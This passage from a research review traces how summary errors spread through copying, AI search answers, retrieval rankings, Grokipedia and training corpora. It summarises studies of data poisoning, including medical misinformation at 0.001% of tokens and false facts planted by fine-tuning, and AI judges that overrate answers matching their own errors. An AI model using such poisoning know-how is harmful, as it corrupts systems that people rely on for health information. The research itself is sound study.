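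Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. All three studies used questions with fixed answers or numbers. A free-form summary can go wrong in many more ways, so these figures probably overstate how often two models would write the same false sentence.

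The same limit seems to apply to invented references. When at least three of Naser's ten models named the same work, it was real 95.6% of the time, so models seldom invented identical references. But some inventions recur. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises a paper about "Education Governance and Datafication", a work that doesn't exist, although its two supposed authors do. The paper examined 137 sources and found duplicates in nearly 30% of cases, according to the abstract reposted by Zhuanzhiai. It describes the inventions as predictable recombinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords, so a repeat doesn't prove that anyone copied. Models may also not be the only cause. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay (2025) uses the "Education Governance and Datafication" reference,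 which had 43 citations in Google Scholar, to argue that such references existed before language models.

Shared mistakes would make the estimate R ≈ D ÷ T far too low. Suppose 100 people each give a chatbot the original drug study, and 40 of the summaries read "The drug eases pain." That is one distinct error in 40 faulty summaries, so D ÷ T is 0.025. By the physicists' formula, almost nobody used the original, although everybody did. The formula for f doesn't depend on this estimate, but it needs values of M and R from another source, such as tests in which researchers control what each writer sees.

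Correlated errors are also harder to repair. When Kim and colleagues had one model judge the answers of others, the judge overrated less accurate models because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. If a writer asks a second model to check a summary, that model may likewise miss errors it would have made itself, which would lower c.

### Are all errors equally likely to be copied?

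Adamic and colleagues found that some versions of Facebook posts were copied more than others. Versions with stray text from the site's buttons were only a quarter as popular as versions without it, and misspelled versions did slightly worse. Versions with a challenge of the form "95% of you won't copy this, but the 5% who … will" had about 11 copies on average, compared with 7 overall. Slightly shorter versions also had a small advantage.

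Dropping "in 40 hospital patients" makes a sentence shorter and more general, which makes it easier to reuse. If writers prefer such sentences, overgeneralisations should spread more than a neutral model predicts. But chain messages on Facebook are a poor guide to how people restate research, and none of these studies measures whether bolder summaries are copied more often.

The original model can also be extended to include a preference for copying faulty or accurate restatements. If writers copy a faulty restatement s times as readily as an accurate one, the chance that a copied restatement is faulty changes from f to sf ÷ (sf + 1 − f). At the starting values, s = 2 raises the long-run share of faulty restatements from 38% to 69%. If faults put writers off, so that s = 0.5, the share falls to 18%. The result is more sensitive to this preference than to any single improvement in the table,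 but nobody has a good estimate of s for machine summaries.

In the model, each new error differs from all earlier ones. But if summaries tend to broaden claims, writers who start from different restatements can arrive at the same overly broad sentence.

### One system with millions of readers

A thousand careless bloggers will make many different mistakes, and a reader who compares a few of their posts may notice that they disagree. If a search engine gives all of the bloggers the same mistake, the expected number of faulty posts may be no higher, but the posts will agree, so readers have less reason to check them.

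The database that gave several correct citations the same wrong page is a small example, and the citing authors could not have prevented the error however careful they were. An AI answer is less uniform than a database entry because its wording changes from one search to the next, but differently worded answers can still omit the same information.

A system that fetches the original study for every answer has an R of 1. It can still misread the study, but an error in one answer doesn't affect the next, and it starts a lineage only if someone publishes the answer. Web search doesn't guarantee that a system will fetch the original, because it can return a restatement instead. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* found that models with web search still invented some references.

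Tools built for searching academic papers do better. Tay tested 100 references from such tools and found that they almost never invent one, because they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to check each citation. They do copy small mistakes from the index they search, and they sometimes cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't support. In the model, fetching the source raises R, but M stays above zero.

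### Models with people and AI systems together

Simkin and Roychowdhury's model has only one kind of writer. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (Bos and Bosi, 2026) models people and an AI system that affect each other. People pick up distortions from each other and from the AI system, and remove some by checking. The AI system then retrains on a mixture of its old data and what people now believe.

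Let A be the share of information that people get from AI, v the share of distortion that checking removes in each period, and g the factor by which sharing between people magnifies distortions. Without the filter on AI output that Bos and Bosi also consider, their equations imply that distortions die out if

(1 − v) × [g(1 − A) + A] < 1

Suppose people get 30% of their information from AI and checking removes 10% of distortions. If sharing doesn't magnify distortions (g = 1), the left side is 0.9 and distortions fade. If sharing magnifies them by 20% (g = 1.2), the left side is about 1.03 and distortions grow. The amount of new social data in each round of retraining affects how fast distortions fade or grow, but not which of the two they do.

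The copying model has no such threshold, and its errors always level off at or above M. Bos and Bosi's equations differ in assuming no steady supply of new errors, so distortions below the threshold shrink to nothing. Above it, they grow without limit, which can't happen in reality, and Bos and Bosi describe the equations as an approximation for beliefs close to the truth. Their model is useful for showing that checking and sharing can determine whether distortions shrink or grow. It has not yet been used for forecasts because the values of g and v are unknown.

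Bos and Bosi also describe a 2026 model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, in which AI agents reduce people's own effort to learn. In the copying model, this would lower R. If AI answers cut the chance that a writer opens the original from 20% to 10%, the long-run share would rise from 38% to 55%, even if the accuracy of the answers did not change.

Simulations with language models suggest that M and c aren't fixed either. *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models* (2025) gave models different personalities and biases and had them rewrite claims up to 30 times. After the first distortions appeared, chains of models with mixed personalities quickly made them worse. Because the researchers instructed the models to be biased, the results don't show how quickly errors grow in ordinary summaries, but they suggest that the rate of new errors can depend on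 how earlier writers changed a text.

Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, tested whether an error becomes more common when models read what other models have published. Four models wrote short articles about twelve facts over five rounds. In every round, the models received three false accounts for each accurate one. From the third round, the models in half of the runs also received the articles from the previous round, while those in the other half received outside material instead.

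By the last round, the complete false claim appeared in 7.29 percentage points more of the articles when the models received earlier articles as input, but explicit endorsement of the claim was 8.33 points lower. The models had often attributed the claim to other people, which left every detail available to the next writer. For instance, an article might state that some accounts place a launch on one date and others on another, without saying which is correct.

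Liu then removed the false details from some of the earlier articles and had models write again from the edited versions. For the twelve main facts, this barely changed how often the error came back, probably because the outside accounts still contained it. Liu deliberately kept a large amount of false material in the test, so the 7.29 points can't be used as a rate for the web.

These results make the repair rate harder to define. A writer who changes "the drug eases pain" to "some sites report that the drug eases pain" makes the sentence more cautious but does not restore the mention of the 40 hospital patients. The change counts as a repair only if the next writer keeps the caution.

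## Testing whether the error reaches search results and AI answers

The copying model assumes that writers come across restatements by chance, but on the web, search engines and AI systems largely determine which pages people find. A faulty page therefore has to pass through several steps before its error can appear in an answer. Outsiders can observe some of these steps and must infer the rest.

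### Five steps from a page to an answer

Suppose a blogger has just published "The drug eases pain", based on a summary of the study of 40 hospital patients.

| Step | What happens | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling | A program copies the post | Only the blogger can see the visit, in the website's server log |
| Indexing | The search engine adds the copy to its index | A search for an exact sentence may find the post |
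| Ranking | The engine orders pages for a query | The results page, but not the results of queries that the AI system writes itself |
| Choice of passage | The system places some of the text beside the question | Usually nothing |
| Writing | The model writes the answer | The answer and any links |

A researcher who checks only Google's results for the error could miss a page that ChatGPT uses. In data from the marketing company Ahrefs for early 2026, 28.3% of the 1,000 pages that ChatGPT cited most had no visible ranking in Google, according to EMARKETER's *AI citations leave top search rankings behind as YouTube gains influence*.

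Links are also an incomplete record of what the model read, and some answers have none. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, 327 of 3,481 medical AI Overviews (9.4%) cited no source, and overviews were less likely to cite sources when questions were longer, more complex or riskier. Frequent citing does not indicate accuracy either. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 gave links in 97.8% of its responses and was right 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro gave links in 84.7% and was right 93.7% of the time.

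A planted word such as bixonimania can show that a page passed all five steps. Ordinary errors are rarely that distinctive, so most researchers have studied the cited pages instead.

### How many cited sources are machine-written?

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions in English about the environment (280), health (257) and politics (175), using the web pages that ordinary users see. The four systems cited 26,266 different sources, and the researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them. Pangram, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text, classed 3,056 of these (16%) as AI-generated.

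The differences between the systems were large:

| System | Different sources cited | Classed as AI-generated | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 6,007 | 1,614 | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 5,168 | 782 | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 5,636 | 472 | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 10,453 | 765 | 7.3% |

The reported shares don't all seem to use the same denominator. Dividing each count by all the sources the system cited changes the shares by at most about one percentage point and leaves their order the same.

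By topic, the share was 16.3% for health, 13.3% for the environment and 11.1% for politics. These figures are less certain because their denominators include pages that the researchers couldn't read, which lowers the shares, while pages cited by several systems seem to count more than once, which raises them. The questions also came from different sources, with those on health and politics coming from people trying out AI search systems in 2025 and those on the environment from users of a climate chatbot in 2023.

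The overall 16% is probably too low, because the detector, Pangram, misses some machine-written text. It made no mistakes on 200 human texts from before 2022 or on 200 texts that the researchers had newer models write. But when it was tested on 105 recent articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated news, it classed 33 (31.4%) as human. If all 105 were machine-written, and Pangram misses the same share of machine-written pages among those cited, the true figure would be about 23% (16% ÷ 0.686). But some of the 105 may have had human authors, and news articles may be harder or easier to classify than health pages. Pangram also can't reliably distinguish model-written articles from human-written ones that a model polished.

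Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check whether the AI-generated pages were accurate, and they point out that machine-written text isn't necessarily of low quality. A machine summary of the drug study may mention the 40 patients and the hospital, while a human blogger leaves them out. The 16% therefore measures how often these systems rely on pages that could contain a machine's summary errors, not how many of those pages actually contain them.

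It also doesn't show that the systems prefer such pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimated that about one in four crawlable pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026. The two studies used different definitions and samples, but a share of 16% to 23% among cited sources doesn't suggest that machine-written pages are over-represented.

The machine-written sources came from many websites. Of the 6,258 sites whose pages the researchers could read, 1,754 had at least one source classed as AI-generated, and two-thirds of those had exactly one. The 35 sites with the most such pages supplied only about a quarter of the total, so a search company that blocked them would leave most of the machine-written sources in place. Some of the 35 appeared to be entirely machine-written, such as an environmental site whose 62 cited pages were all classed as AI-generated. Others, including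 Reddit (12%) and Wikipedia (1.3%), had a small share of such pages.

### When most of the available pages are synthetic

An audit shows which pages a system cited but not which ones it passed over. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) built a small search system in which they could observe both. They took 1,000 questions with known answers from MS MARCO, a standard collection for testing search programs, and used Google to find ten web pages for each. GPT-5-nano, a small language model, then wrote 20 new articles per question, each combining a random selection of the ten pages. They told the model to write like a specialist in search optimisation and to use distinctive keywords from the originals.

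The researchers added one synthetic article per question in each of 20 rounds, so by the end 20 of each question's 30 pages (67%) were synthetic. In each round, a ranking program chose ten pages and a model wrote an answer from them. The researchers tested ranking with BM25, a standard keyword method, and separately with a language model. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for keyword ranking and the second is for ranking by the language model.

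| Synthetic share of all pages | Synthetic share of the top ten | Synthetic share of cited pages | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 68% / 68% |
| 33% | 43% / 45% | 56% / 53% | 69% / 70% |
| 50% | 68% / 76% | 77% / 79% | 69% / 71% |
| 67% | 81% / 80% | 87% / 82% | 68% / 70% |

If the ranking had ignored who wrote the pages, about 67% of the top ten would have been synthetic in the last round. The actual figure was about 80%, so ranking increased the synthetic share, but most of that share came from the number of articles added. The answering model then increased the share further. With keyword ranking, only 13% of the final citations went to the original pages, which the model had used to build all the others.

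Accuracy held steady because adding the synthetic articles made the average page better. A stronger model, used as a judge, marked 67% of them as correct, compared with 52% of the original pages. Yu and colleagues call this state "deceptively healthy", because an operator who monitors only accuracy would not notice that the system had almost stopped using the original pages.

Because the pages are no longer independent, a mistake in one original could recur in most of the top ten results. Yu and colleagues did not measure how often this happened. They also scored answers against short reference answers, which would miss many summary errors. If the question were "Does the drug ease pain?", an article that left out the 40 hospital patients could still count as correct.

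In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the synthetic articles with deliberately misleading ones. In the last round, these made up about 19% of the top ten under keyword ranking, but almost none when the language model ranked the pages. The answering model rarely cited the misleading articles that got through, and the share of correct answers fell only from 68% to 66%. So the system filtered out plainly bad pages better than plausible copies. An overgeneralised summary is more like the plausible copies, since it is fluent, on topic and mostly right.

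### Do rankings favour machine-written text?

The synthetic articles in this experiment had an advantage in their keywords. To test whether ranking programs rank text higher simply because a model wrote it, researchers need pairs of passages with the same meaning, one by a person and one by a model. In 2024, Dai and colleagues compared human-written passages with rewrites by the language model Llama 2 and found that several programs ranked the rewrites higher. They named this effect source bias.

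The programs they studied are dense retrievers. A dense retriever converts the question and each passage into a list of numbers and ranks passages by how closely their numbers match the question's. It can match "eases pain" with "relieves aches", even though the two phrases share no words.

In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) repeated the test with four dense retrievers and got the same result. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, for instance, the retriever ANCE ranked the human version of the right passage first for 15.3% of claims and the machine version first for 24.7%. The difference is 9.4 points, or 47% of the average of the two, which they write as −47 because the machine version did better.

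All four retrievers had learned from MS MARCO, in which people had marked the passages that answer each question. Xion and Nejdl therefore also tested retrievers that had not yet had this training, and the consistent bias disappeared:

| Retriever | Test questions | Before MS MARCO training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | SciFact | +19.9 | −25.5 |
| Contriever | Natural Questions | +17.7 | −22.6 |
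| E5 | SciFact | −117.2 | −37.7 |
| E5 | Natural Questions | +51.0 | −17.2 |

Before the training, Contriever favoured human text, while E5 favoured human text on one set and machine text on the other. Afterwards, both favoured machine text on both sets. Training on machine-written passages also produced a strong preference for machine text, and this preference could become more common as such passages enter the collections that developers use.

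*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the pattern on a larger scale, with 13 retrievers and 14 sets of questions. The five retrievers trained mainly on human relevance judgments favoured machine text in all 70 combinations of retriever and question set, and the preference was statistically significant in 61. The other eight retrievers gave mixed results, and one strongly preferred human text on most sets. The machine passages were often shorter than the human ones, but lengthening them did not reverse the preference for machine text.

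The preference was usually modest. Huang and colleagues compared the human and machine shares of the top five results, giving more weight to higher-ranked results. One retriever scored about −0.10 on Natural Questions, which means roughly 45% human and 55% machine text.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Huang and colleagues found that passages people had marked as relevant, like machine-written text, tend to use more predictable wording than other passages. A retriever could learn to rank passages higher for their wording as well as their content. But the correlation between predictability and ranking score was tiny, at most 0.033 in size, and when Xion and Nejdl measured predictability using the retrievers themselves, it matched relevance barely better than chance, so predictable wording can be only part of the explanation.

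*How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) finds no consistent bias in keyword ranking either. The original finding therefore applies to one common type of retriever, not to search in general.

It is unclear how much this affects commercial search engines, which combine many signals and don't publish how they weigh them. A split of 55% to 45% means that machine passages appear about 1.2 times as readily as human ones. Take the extreme case in the copying model, where machines wrote all the faulty restatements, people wrote all the accurate ones, and writers copied in proportion to what they saw. The long-run faulty share would then rise from 38% to about 50% at the starting values. The real effect should be smaller, because people also make errors and many machine summaries are accurate. Because the paired passages were meant to have the same meaning, these experiments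 don't test whether "the drug eases pain" would outrank a sentence that mentions the 40 patients.

### Grokipedia as a source for other AI systems

Grokipedia, Elon Musk's encyclopedia, is the best-documented case of a machine-written reference work that other AI systems cite. Its articles come from Grok, a language model made by Musk's company xAI. It launched on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 entries, according to *What did Elon change?* (2025), which compares it with Wikipedia. The two encyclopedias cite many of the same sources, but a smaller proportion of Grokipedia's are reliable by the standards of Wikipedia's editors. Grokipedia articles without a Creative Commons licence were 3.2 times as likely as their Wikipedia counterparts to cite a source that those editors consider generally unreliable.

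Weak sources don't make every article wrong. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) finds many errors but also credits Grokipedia with turning up details from obscure parts of the internet.

Other AI systems cite Grokipedia. Law (2026), in *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, counted about 356,000 citations of it in a database of AI answers, mostly from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, a chatbot-style version of Google search. Wikipedia had 24.9 million, about 70 times as many. Law estimated that Wikipedia received 1,615 times as many visits from search engines, so Grokipedia is much closer to Wikipedia in AI citations than in search traffic. Law works for Ahrefs, which sells tools for tracking such citations. Law doesn't state how many answers the database contains, so the count can't show how likely a user is to see a Grokipedia citation.

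The audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos suggests that this is uncommon for their three topics. Grokipedia is not among the 35 sites with the most sources classed as AI-generated, although 11 such sources were enough for a site to be listed. The detector may have missed some Grokipedia articles, but most of the machine-written pages evidently came from lesser-known sites.

Grokipedia's prominence also changed quickly, rising in Google's results after the launch and then falling. An analyst quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Seeing Decline In Google Search Visibility* found that ChatGPT, AI Mode and AI Overviews all began to recommend it less in late January or early February 2026, as it was also losing visibility in Google. Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Continues To Drop in Search Visibility And AI Search Visibility* (2026) reports further falls in the spring, which were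 continuing when it was updated in August. The timing suggests that a lower search ranking can reduce a site's presence in AI answers, even in ChatGPT. But the companies may have acted separately on the same concerns about the site, and many pages that ChatGPT cites don't rank in Google.

When a page falls in search rankings, fewer people see its errors, but the errors remain. Readers can propose corrections to Grokipedia, and Grok is supposed to review them. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April*, examined more than 225,000 suggested edits on 34,519 pages. They found no decisions after late April, and 13,002 suggestions were waiting. Before then, the system had accepted 76.5% of factual corrections, often within minutes. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the body text. When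 their article appeared in August, the page on SpaceX still didn't mention the company's stock-market launch in June.

Grok has since started checking articles again, including those on Barack Obama and Musk, according to Монахова's Russian news report *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска*. But for at least three months before that, almost no errors were fixed at the source, while other systems could still cite the pages.

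DiResta and Robertson warn that outdated claims could spread into answers elsewhere, but they did not trace an example. Citation counts can't show whether this happens, because a system may cite Grokipedia for a correct sentence. Researchers could use the freeze to test it by looking for saved answers from the summer of 2026 that gave an outdated fact and linked to a frozen Grokipedia page, then checking whether the other linked pages had the new information. If they did, Grokipedia would be the likely source, although the model could also have learned the old fact in training.

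## Testing whether later models learn the error

If a model repeats an outdated fact with web search switched off, it probably learned the fact in training. A model can learn an error from a web page only if developers keep the page when they turn a crawl into a training corpus, and if the claim appears often enough in training for the model to repeat it.

### From a crawl to a training corpus

Many corpora start from Common Crawl. Between 2019 and 2026, each of its crawls captured 2.74 billion pages on average, and 58% of all captures had at least 500 characters of main text, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. Developers then process the text in several steps. The blogger's post "The drug eases pain" might fare as follows:

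| Step | What the software does | What can happen to the post |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling | Copies publicly accessible pages | The crawler collects the post but may not reach the study |
| Text extraction | Strips out code, menus and adverts | The sentence survives |
| Removal of duplicates | Deletes identical and nearly identical pages | Pasted copies shrink to one, while reworded copies stay |
| Quality filtering | Scores pages and discards those with low scores | A clearly written post passes |
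| Mixing | Sets how much text comes from each collection | The model meets the post once, several times or never |

The first step already favours restatements. Common Crawl probably underrepresents sites with paywalls or logins, according to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, so the corpus may lack a journal article but include ten free posts about it. A model trained on that corpus can't learn about the 40 hospital patients from the study itself, which has the same effect as a low source-reading rate, R.

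Text extraction can also create errors, as it probably did with "vegetative electron microscopy". Removing duplicate text helps against errors that spread by copy and paste. *FictionalQA* (2025), summarising earlier research, reports that careful removal makes models memorise less and often improves their overall performance. But removing duplicates does little when many summaries express the same overgeneralisation in different words.

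Quality filters often rely on a language model's judgment. One widely used classifier scores pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, based on ratings by the model Llama 3 70B. A score like this doesn't depend on whether a page matches the study it describes.

### How much web text is machine-written?

Recent estimates of the AI-generated share of the web range from 10% to 50%, largely because researchers counted different things. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* covers all crawlable pages, old and new. In the Pew study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled English pages and separately examined those published since ChatGPT's release. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled websites when they first appeared in the Internet Archive. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, from Graphite, the marketing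 firm where Druck and Smith work, counts only articles.

| Study | Text counted | Period | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | All crawlable pages | August 2026 | 24% |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | English-only pages | August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated English pages published since ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
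| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language websites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles | Early 2026 | 50% |

All four studies include some text that a person wrote and a model edited. Graphite counts an article only if it is mainly machine-written.

The gap between 10% and 33% for English pages is hard to explain, since both studies took pages from Common Crawl and used the same detector, Open Pangram. Pew's 10% isn't corrected for text that the detector misses, but if the detector catches about 73% of machine-written pages and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, the corrected share is still only about 13%. Much of the remaining gap may come from the settings. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* used a threshold that flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, compared with about 1% in the Pew study, and then used a statistical model to remove the excess.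 It also left out pages with little text. Until the two results are reconciled, the machine-written share of existing English pages is uncertain by a factor of about three.

The two 35% figures cover different periods, so they agree less closely than they seem to. Dolezal and colleagues estimated the share at one point in 2025, while the Pew figure covers everything published since late 2022. The Pew figure also relies on pages with a publication date in their code, and only 10% to 15% of pages have one.

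Graphite found that the machine-written share of new articles had been flat since early 2025. The machine-written share of all pages can still rise, because new pages are more often machine-written than old ones.

Detectors work best on text written entirely by a model. The three that Graphite used missed fewer than 2% of such articles on average, but Graphite did not test them on drafts that a person had rewritten. Detectors also do worse outside English. Open Pangram detected only 36% of machine-written texts in a multilingual test set, most of it from 2023-era models.

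A larger share of machine-written text doesn't necessarily mean more false claims. Dolezal and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini pick out up to five checkable claims from each website, and 50 people looked them up. Months with more machine-written text did not have significantly more refuted claims. But each person checked claims from only five websites, or about eight websites a month at most in total, so the test could easily have missed a real increase. It also measured whether claims were true, not whether they matched a source, so "the drug eases pain" could pass even if the source didn't support it.

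### Web pages that developers have models rewrite

Developers also put machine-written text into training corpora on purpose, by having one model rewrite or summarise web pages and training another on the results. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) cites a project that rewrote two trillion tokens (the words and word pieces that models process).

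Niklaus and colleagues compared instructions for rewriting web text. In each experiment, a small model rewrote about 10.5 billion tokens, for example as a summary, a list of questions and answers, or a maths problem with its solution. They mixed the rewrites with an equal amount of original web text and trained a new model on 21 billion tokens. They averaged its scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning.

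| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Web pages with high quality scores | 11.82 |
| The same pages plus summaries of them | 13.01 |
| The best existing web corpus tested | 13.77 |
| The same pages plus questions and answers | 14.45 |
| The same pages plus tables | 14.83 |
| The same pages plus maths problems | 15.31 |

Training on summaries worked better than training on more of the pages they came from, but no better than training on the best web corpus. Models trained only on rewrites scored lower in every format than models that also trained on original text. For step-by-step tutorials, the score fell from 14.30 to 12.32.

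Using larger models for the rewriting brought little benefit. With the maths instruction, a model with 1 billion weights produced better training text than one with 27 billion. Niklaus and colleagues therefore used a model with 1.7 billion weights to build FinePhrase, a public collection of 486 billion rewritten tokens. This saves a great deal of computing, but in Zeng's message-passing chains a model of similar size lost many more facts than a stronger one did.

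The test scores don't measure whether the rewrites are accurate. In one comparison, two models of the same size wrote maths problems. One always gave a complete solution and the other did so only 68% of the time, but the second model produced better training text. Its text was more varied, which evidently mattered more than completeness.

*Recycling the Web* (2025) offers an indirect test of accuracy. Adding rewritten pages to the original ones raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on general knowledge from 51.3% to 54.3% and its score on a test of common misconceptions from 23.4% to 26.6%. The rewrites did more good than harm overall, but the model could still have learned some new errors, and the extra text may have helped simply by adding variety.

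Direct checks of machine-written text are less reassuring. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) compares 10,000 real documents with two sets of 10,000 that models wrote for training. Factual errors appeared in 1.8% of the real documents, 15.1% of those from the smaller-scale system and 8.7% of those from the larger-scale one. About a third of each set had no facts to check, and among the rest the rates were 2.6%, 23.0% and 12.7%. These models were writing new documents, which leaves more room for invention than rewriting existing ones does.

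*Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) provides real examples of model rewrites, though they weren't made for training. Models condensed patients' accounts of their illnesses into the style of a medical case. In 34% of the rewrites of the most personal accounts, the model stated an age that the patient had not given, and the age was usually wrong. Depending on the style of the account, 19% or 29% of rewrites included a measurement or drug dose that wasn't in the source. The models seem to have filled the gaps with details typical of a medical case.

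Some developers try to prevent such additions. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a method that ties everything the new model should memorise to a passage from Wikipedia. It warns that other methods can add claims that are not in the source, which the new model then learns. Comparing rewritten pages with their sources claim by claim, as Xu and colleagues did for AI Overviews, would give the new-error rate, M, for those pages.

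Rewriting can also multiply errors that are already on the web. FinePhrase turns web pages into questions and answers, tables, tutorials and maths problems. If the blogger's post is rewritten in all four formats, the claim that "the drug eases pain" enters the corpus in four new versions, and software that looks for duplicates is unlikely to match them.

### How often must a model see a false statement?

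The number of repetitions a model needs to learn a claim varies. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the model was more likely to recall facts that appeared more often in its training text, and that this pattern emerged early in training. Larger models memorise text after fewer repetitions, according to research that *FictionalQA* summarises.

Controlled experiments give a rough idea of how many false documents it takes for a model to learn an error. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers further trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on documents about 40 false facts. The model accepted the false facts 8% of the time with one document per fact, 28% with 100, and 32% with 500, so most of the increase came within the first 100 documents. In a full training corpus, billions of unrelated pages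 would surround the false ones, so the same number of documents would probably have less effect.

When a model learns a claim, the variety of examples it sees can matter as much as their number. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught a model 20 invented facts one after another, either by repeating one statement of each fact or by giving varied examples. After the last fact, the model correctly answered 2.9% of questions about the first 19 if it had seen repeated statements, and 36.8% if it had seen varied examples. A model may therefore retain a summary error better when many writers reword it than when they paste it. Developers create the same kind of variety when they rewrite training text.

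Alber and colleagues (2025) tested a much smaller proportion of false text in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning*. They replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a popular training corpus with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, that share would be 10 million tokens, or 20,000 pages of 500 tokens each. An overgeneralisation that appears in thousands of summaries could approach this amount, though a single careless post would be far below it.

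It isn't clear whether the number of false pages or their share of the corpus matters more. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, cites work by Souly and colleagues in which the number of documents needed to corrupt a model stayed nearly constant. If ordinary errors behave the same way, a larger corpus will not weaken their effect. But that work concerned deliberate attacks, in which all the planted documents push the model in the same direction.

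A false statement can also influence a model that no longer repeats it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), researchers trained models on false Facebook posts and asked them how many charges there had been for deliberately lit fires. The true number was 24. Early in training, the models gave the false figure of 183 in 22 of 48 replies, and by the end in only 3. But the researchers also compared the answers with limits of 50 and 100, and the number of results above the limit, and therefore too high, rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Models trained on neutral text ended with 68 wrong results, and models that had seen corrections ended with 48.

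A researcher who looks only for the exact false figure would conclude that it had mostly disappeared from these models. In the drug example, a later model might never write "the drug eases pain" but still recommend the drug to someone at home with a sore back. Tests should therefore include questions whose answers depend on the claim.

### When true statements compete with the false one

Most errors appear on the web alongside accurate statements on the same subject. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) gave models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights extra training on true and false versions of 52 simple facts, such as the capital of France, and varied the proportion of false versions.

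| False share of the extra training text | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, with a peak of about 64% |

About 25% to 35% of answers matched neither version, so with an even split, the true answer usually kept a small lead. It may have led because the models had already learned these facts in their original training. They would not have that advantage with a new drug study.

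Models tended to prefer the true answer for a long stretch of training and then switch suddenly to the false one, so a single test partway through can be misleading. Well-known, concrete facts were easier to overwrite than specialised ones, the opposite of what one might expect. However, Churina and colleagues trained the models only on these facts, so the percentages overstate the effect to expect from ordinary web text.

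Krestnikov removed the head start by training models from scratch. Each maths problem in the training text appeared twice, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then measured how the model divided its probability, P, between the right answer and all the wrong answers that the error generator could have produced:

share = P(right) ÷ [P(right) + sum of P(each possible wrong answer)]

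A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. When the wrong answers were random, a model with 86 million weights scored 59.0%, while smaller models showed no preference for the truth. When the wrong answers all followed one consistent false rule, the 86-million-weight model also showed no preference, scoring 48.8%. There was some preference for the truth over one differently designed false rule, but Krestnikov has not confirmed why.

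In larger models, with up to about 3 billion weights, the share fell from 55% to 43% when the models could learn which wrong answer to expect. Training may therefore filter out some scattered errors but not those with a pattern. Misprints are scattered, but overgeneralisations mostly go in one direction, and different language models often make the same mistakes. So training may be poor at filtering out the most consistent errors in machine summaries. This is only a hypothesis, because it extends results from small models and maths problems to prose about research.

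The drug example is even harder because the accurate sentence does not contradict the faulty one. A model can learn both "the drug eased pain in 40 hospital patients" and "the drug eases pain" and produce whichever suits the question. Adding accurate pages to the corpus may teach the model the detail without making it less likely to repeat the broad claim.

### Model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) illustrated it with a single variable. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) lists their paper among those that study collapse by repeatedly estimating a normal distribution, or bell curve.

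Suppose the drug's relief lasts 6 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 2 hours. The first model is only an estimate of that average and standard deviation from 100 real patients. It generates 100 imaginary patients, the second model makes its estimates from those alone, and so on.

Each batch adds a random error to the average. If σ is the standard deviation and n is the number of patients in a batch, the variance of the average after t batches is

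t × σ² ÷ n = t × 4 ÷ 100

After the first batch this is 0.04, so the typical error is 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes. After 100 batches it is 4, and the typical error is 2 hours.

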